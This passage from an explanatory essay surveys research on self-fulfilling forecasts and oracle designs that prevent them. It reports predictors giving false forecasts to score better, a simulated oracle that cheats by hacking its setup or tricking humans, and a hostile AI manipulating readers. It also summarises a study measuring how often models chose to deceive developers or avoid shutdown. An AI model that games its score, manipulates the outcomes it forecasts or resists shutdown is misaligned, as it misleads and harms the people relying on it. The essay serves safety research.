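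Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and response functions drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. A forecast that gives an outcome a probability of 1 and causes that outcome gets a perfect score under the squared penalty, so Finnveden's expectation can hold in a case like Kosoy's, where announcing B guarantees B.

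With two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can nearly remove the problem. If we know a limit on how steeply *f* can change, then for any margin of error there is a proper scoring rule whose best forecast is within that margin of the true probability. But such a rule penalises errors very unevenly. If the slope limit is 1 and the margin is 0.01, the rule in their proof penalises a small error near a probability of two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They proved that every rule that achieves such margins has this kind of unevenness.

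Such a rule also still always favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. In the earlier bank example, these are forecasts of 90% and 5%.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every *f* within a given slope limit. When the forecast has little influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

To estimate how large the errors might be, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The distance between the forecast and true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. Across their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common, and with two outcomes some fairly large errors occurred even when the forecast had little influence. These toy models show what the scoring can reward, but not how large the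 errors would be in real forecasts.

### Treating the effect as given

The result changes if the predictor ignores its forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose it announces *p*, observes the resulting probability *q* = *f*(*p*), and chooses its next forecast to score best against that *q*, even though the new forecast will change *q* again. Under a strictly proper rule the best choice is *q* itself, so the predictor applies *f* repeatedly, as in Maxwell's mechanisms, and reaches a fixed point if the process converges. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeated gradient descent also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that a prediction market ends close to one if each trader is small.

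Ordinary gradient descent treats outcomes as given in this way, even when training is online. A commenter on Byrnes's manipulation post explained this in 2019 with the example of a system that predicts European laws. If it predicts a law about potatoes and the actual law is about corn, training makes "corn" more likely, and no step searches for the forecast that would be most accurate once its own effects are included. The system settles at whichever fixed point it reaches first.

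This strengthens Maxwell's thesis in a way his essay did not anticipate. A predictor that never accounts for its own influence still tends towards self-fulfilling forecasts if it keeps training on the results of the forecasts it releases, so self-awareness is unnecessary for self-fulfilling prophecies. A self-aware predictor that fully accounts for its influence and maximises its score will usually give a false forecast instead.

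Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an unaware predictor could be safer, since its forecasts are honest and it does not select a fixed point to serve a goal. But it can still reach a bad fixed point, as in the earlier bank and strike examples.

### A hospital where the best score does the most harm

Sometimes no fixed point exists, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also points out. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% leaves the risk at 90%, and any higher forecast reduces it to 20%, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it.

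Gradient descent never settles on a forecast in this case. If the forecast starts at 50%, nine in ten of these patients die, so training raises the forecast. Once it passes 70%, the patients receive extra care and only two in ten die, so training lowers it again. The forecast keeps crossing 70%, and the patients' care changes each time.

A predictor that maximised its score would settle on a forecast of exactly 70%, the closest it can get to the 90% death rate without triggering the extra care. The average squared penalty for this forecast is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for one just above 70%, because most of the patients then survive. The best-scoring forecast therefore causes the highest death rate.

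Engineers might never train a predictor to take its influence into account, but Hudson lists four ways in which it could come to do so anyway:

- It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, whether by design or because it learned to.
- Other selection pressures might favour it, such as competition between companies.
- It might learn from historical data and then carry what it learned into a setting where its forecasts have effects.
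- Its developers might use a training method other than gradient descent.

Maxwell's first mechanism also involves a search, but for a plausible story rather than a good score. In the hospital example, searching for the best score would lead to a forecast of 70%, but searching for a story in which the forecaster is right would fail because there isn't one.

### Text about AI that shapes how AI behaves

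Researchers also use "self-fulfilling" for a different mechanism, in which writing about AI affects the behavior of AI systems trained on it. This mechanism doesn't involve a forecast that changes the event it predicts, or a search for a fixed point.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying what they read about AI. They gave each model 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% when synthetic documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, 51% when the training text included added documents about misbehaving AI, and 31% when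 most discussion of AI was removed.

The researchers based the synthetic documents on situations like those in the main questions, so they also tested the models on questions without matching documents. Documents about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but documents about misbehaving AI made no difference. The evidence that good examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm.

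The benefit also lasted through later training to be a safe and helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

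## Questions and designs meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts

At the end of his November essay, Maxwell proposed a remedy that requires no change to the Predict-O-Matic. Users would ask it what will happen if they ignore its predictions and take no action. He thought the question might also specify that people ignore every other superpredictor, including any built later. If the answer reveals a problem, users can then ask what will happen if they take a particular action.

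### Asking about a world that ignores the forecast

If nobody responds to a forecast, the response function is flat. Suppose 5% of the bank's depositors withdraw when they hear no forecast. In the imagined world, *f*(*p*) is then 5% for every *p*, so 5% is the only fixed point.

This stops Maxwell's first mechanism when the trusted forecaster in the story is the Predict-O-Matic itself. The announcement doesn't change later events in the story, so one revision is enough. The machine also doesn't need to simulate a Predict-O-Matic, since a forecast that affects nobody doesn't change the answer. If it ran the nested simulations anyway, every layer would return 5%.

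None of this helps if people in the imagined world still listen to another forecaster, B. The machine could go on revising B's forecast and the public's response to it, or simulate B simulating itself, so the question has to cover every superpredictor. It also has to cover past forecasts, or each time users repeat the question, the answer will include people's response to the previous answer. But this is awkward once a bank run has begun. If half the depositors withdrew because of Monday's forecast, on Tuesday the machine has to imagine that they ignored it, which contradicts its data.

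As a precaution, Byrnes suggested in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* asking for the least improbable scenario in which people with no access to AI oracles invent a cure for Alzheimer's disease. This removes the forecasters from the imagined world, while Maxwell's question removes only their audience. Without forecasters, there is no superpredictor to trust or simulate, and no earlier answer for people to respond to. Byrnes also saw a benefit in having the system predict what ordinary people might do, because its solutions would more often be ordinary human ones than bizarre ones.

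The commenter who had asked Maxwell about machines A and B suggested putting questions of this kind to a system that models neither itself nor its past predictions. Maxwell replied that this could work. The approach suits some questions better than others. A drug that cures Alzheimer's in a world without oracles should also cure it in ours, but depositors in that world may behave differently from depositors who check the Predict-O-Matic.

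### Asking what follows from an action

Maxwell had suggested something similar in October, and Bunthut had already found a problem with asking about actions. The answer to "what happens if we do A?" depends on when people are likely to do A, which may mostly be when a forecast from the metal box has led them to. If the box's forecasts favour paperclips, A will probably fail to prevent the bad outcome in those cases.

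The problem can also arise with questions that have nothing to do with paperclips. Suppose the bank asks how many depositors will try to withdraw if it caps withdrawals. In the machine's model, nine out of ten caps follow a trusted forecast of a run, and 80% of depositors then try to withdraw. The remaining caps are routine, and 10% of depositors try to withdraw. The machine's answer is therefore 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. If the bank's depositors are calm, the right figure is closer to 10%, but the bank would probably drop the plan after hearing 73%.

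Bunthut proposed asking only questions of the form "Will X happen if I do Y now?", which leave no time for new information between the forecast and the action. In the bank's case, this excludes questions about caps imposed after a later forecast of a run. He justified the rule by backward induction. The last question asked before the event has one correct answer, because no later forecast can interfere. Given that answer, the question before it also has one, and so on back to the present. Bunthut did not think this would work when several people act on their own Predict-O-Matics, and he suspected they would have to coordinate.

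### Scoring only the forecasts nobody sees

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle learns from real cases in which nobody reads its forecast. On each round, the oracle makes a forecast and a random device decides whether to erase it. If the device erases the forecast, nobody reads it, and the engineers score it against what happens. Otherwise, people read and use the forecast, but the engineers don't score it. A scored forecast therefore can't influence the outcome it is scored against.

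Armstrong illustrated this with a small simulation. The forecast *x* is a number from −5 to 5, and the penalty is (*x* − *y*)², where *y* is the outcome. The average outcome given the forecast is *f*(*x*), which has two ordinary fixed points, −2 and 4. The slope of *f* is 2 at the first and about −0.83 at the second, so repeated forecasts move away from −2 and towards 4. But outcomes vary much more at 4, so the expected penalty is 16 there and 1 at −2. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the oracle gets a perfect score by hacking the setup or tricking the humans.

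He first tested a "deluded" oracle, which ignores its own influence and forecasts the average of all past outcomes. Of 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, 69.3% converged to 4, and the rest got stuck at the lower limit of −5. An oracle that took its influence into account and could try 101 forecasts found the cheat at 2.5 and kept using it.

The counterfactual oracle used the deluded oracle's averaging method, but only on rounds with an erasure, which happened one time in ten. On those rounds the world received a forecast of 0, whatever the oracle had computed. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so the oracle's forecast converged to 1. The cheat at 2.5 didn't work on those rounds because the world never received the oracle's forecast, so the forecast couldn't affect the outcome.

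Armstrong argued that such a forecast is easier to interpret than a self-confirming one, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. He also proposed comparing the oracle's forecasts with and without assuming erasure, to estimate how manipulative a forecast might be. In the simulation, that could mean comparing the forecasts of 4 and 1.

The design doesn't depend on whether the oracle is self-aware, because a forecast that the device erases has no influence for the oracle to overlook or exploit. However, the oracle must treat each round separately and not give up accuracy in one round to score better in a later one.

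One weakness is that the answer leaves out the forecast's real effect. In Armstrong's simulation, the average outcome is 2 when people read the forecast of 1. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise that nobody learns it is false. The objection applies equally to Maxwell's question about ignored forecasts.

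Earlier forecasts can also affect later rounds. Armstrong's simulation rules this out by making each outcome depend only on the current forecast. But if the public keeps responding to the last gadget forecast it saw, erasing today's forecast doesn't remove the effect of yesterday's. An accurate counterfactual oracle's answers would then rise from 10% towards 25%, as in Maxwell's third mechanism.

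A LessWrong commenter pointed out another weakness, which arises when several groups build counterfactual oracles for the same market. When one group's device erases a forecast, the other groups' forecasts usually remain public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. Suppose two companies forecast gadget sales, each independently erases one forecast in ten, and the public treats silence as a forecast of zero. Both forecasts settle at about 21.7%, the solution to *x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6*x*. A single counterfactual oracle would forecast 10%, and the self-fulfilling forecast is 25%. This is close to Maxwell's case of two machines without self-knowledge. The commenter said the groups could avoid the problem if they used the same random device in the same way, which would bring both forecasts back to 10%.

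### Language models that predict other AI systems

Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the scoring results in the previous section, applied these ideas to language models in 2022. He argued that training on existing text, which Byrnes had called postdiction, is compatible with learning to reason like a counterfactual oracle. Training on human ratings, by contrast, rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. He also warned that training on existing text doesn't guarantee how a model will respond to new prompts.

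Existing text may include the output of earlier, similar models. Treutlein showed with simple examples that a model trained on the output of its own copies could settle on one answer, cycle or diverge, much like the repeated forecasts in Maxwell's mechanisms. A capable model might also simulate the process that produced its training text, including a copy of itself that simulates another copy. It could then go directly to a fixed point, the shortcut Maxwell had wondered about in October.

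Treutlein suggested ordering models so that each trains only on the output of earlier ones and the first trains only on human text. Every chain of simulations would then end with people, and no model would have several possible fixed points. But forecasts could still drift from one model to the next. For example, if the public reads each model's gadget forecast and the next model learns from the resulting sales, the forecasts climb towards 25%.

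Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, considered a language model that infers it is predicting its own output. Any output is then a correct prediction, as in the engineer's tautology in Demski's parable. They expected developers to fix this anyway, because such a model would be useless.

They were more worried about models predicting other AI systems. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". The better the text a user asks for, the more likely an AI is to be its author. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was probably played by humans, but one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to AI alignment written next year, the model may predict what a hostile superintelligence would publish to manipulate its readers.

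The model's belief about a hostile author would shape its output just as Bunthut's belief about paperclips shaped the forecast. This doesn't require the model to be self-aware or superintelligent.

Hubinger and colleagues considered a remedy similar to Byrnes's. They would describe a world where powerful AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a language model receives only observations, such as a news report of the disaster, and a superintelligence that already existed could have faked the report.

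This limits how well the remedy can work. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI that already exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes. The probability that the AI is behind the events in the prompt rises to about 1% if they had a 1 in 10 chance of happening without it, and to about 99% if they had a 1 in 100,000 chance. Byrnes's question about a cure has the same problem when people would be very unlikely to find the cure themselves.

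### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson designed a scoring method for predictors that may fully understand their influence. The user asks for a forecast for each possible action, then takes the action with the best one. With a single predictor, a false forecast can earn a better expected score than an honest one, as in an example Hudson takes from earlier research. A good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports the true probabilities, the user takes action 1 and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives action 1 a 20% chance, the user takes action 2, and its expected score improves to −0.56 because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict.

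Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and subtracts the average of the others' scores from each one's score. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user towards a more predictable action, because the others gain just as much. The user judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives. If one predictor gives action 1 a 20% chance and another honestly gives it 50%, the user still takes action 1, and the dishonest predictor gets an expected score of −0.22.

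Hudson proved that under these rules honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can do better if it alone changes its report. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and all the predictors report honestly about it. They have a weaker incentive to be honest about the actions not taken. The proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this competitive form can provide such a guarantee.

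In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained predictors to exploit their influence. When predictors did not compete, their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. Both kept improving when predictors competed. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a predictor had already learned.

The actions need to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. The forecast can still influence which meal the diner orders, so it could still be self-fulfilling.

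The method doesn't depend on self-awareness, because it changes the predictors' incentives, not their information. But Maxwell's mechanisms don't require a predictor to gain anything. Two predictors that rely on machine B could use the same self-fulfilling forecast from B, honestly report the same result, and each score zero. If B then announced that forecast, both predictors would be right, so competition would give neither an incentive to change.

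### Removing the choice among fixed points

LawZero is an organisation developing AI that makes predictions without having goals. In *The Scientist AI*, its researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose instead asking how probable an event would be if the predictor "were to output" a particular number *q*. The answer is *f*(*q*), which has one correct value for each *q* even when *f* has several fixed points.

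*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the predictor on fixed data and never rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts. A separate program then decides which forecast to announce. When several forecasts would come true if announced, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If none would, it can choose one that would come close. In the bank example, a rule favouring safety would select the forecast of 5%.

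This design requires the predictor to understand the effects of its forecasts, although a dualist predictor could do that without recognising itself. The question specifies the announcement, so the predictor has no forecast of its own to revise or simulate. That blocks Maxwell's first two mechanisms unless another superpredictor is involved. Asking repeatedly could still change the answer, but the program would be searching openly for fixed points and could reject a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several such predictors to future work.

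Heitzig wants to remove even the program's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. If the program chose one, it would be making a decision about the founder's future with no basis in the question. Heitzig's oracle would instead report a set of probabilities, or a set of probability distributions for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

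A fixed rule determines the set. Readers may adopt the whole set or any part of it, and the probabilities that result must be exactly those in the set. The oracle reports the smallest set with this property. To find it, the oracle starts with the probability if it gave no answer, adds the probability that would result from announcing that one, and continues with every combination of the values found so far until nothing new appears. (The process may need infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives a version that rounds the answer and always finishes.)

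The answer is often simple if the oracle may report only an interval. Suppose raising the forecast never lowers the resulting probability or makes it jump, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single value within it. Heitzig proved that the interval then runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that repeated questions would reach from that probability. For the gadget, the oracle would report 10% to 25%, the start and end of the drift in Maxwell's third mechanism. If 40% of the bank's depositors would withdraw without a forecast, the oracle would report 40% to 90%.

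Like the LawZero design, this one requires the oracle to model the effects of its answers, whether or not it recognises itself. Forecasts can still influence people, which Heitzig regards as the reason for consulting an oracle. The oracle can no longer choose which prophecy to fulfil, but its starting point still affects the answer. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, and the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. An alternative rule includes all three, giving a range from 10% to 90%, which would be little help to the founder.

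Both designs also need accurate values of *f* for announcements the oracle doesn't make, but only the announcement it makes has an outcome to learn from. For example, a bank whose oracle has always forecast 5% has no record of what its depositors would do after hearing 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues call estimating these values an open problem, and Heitzig lists it among the unanswered questions.
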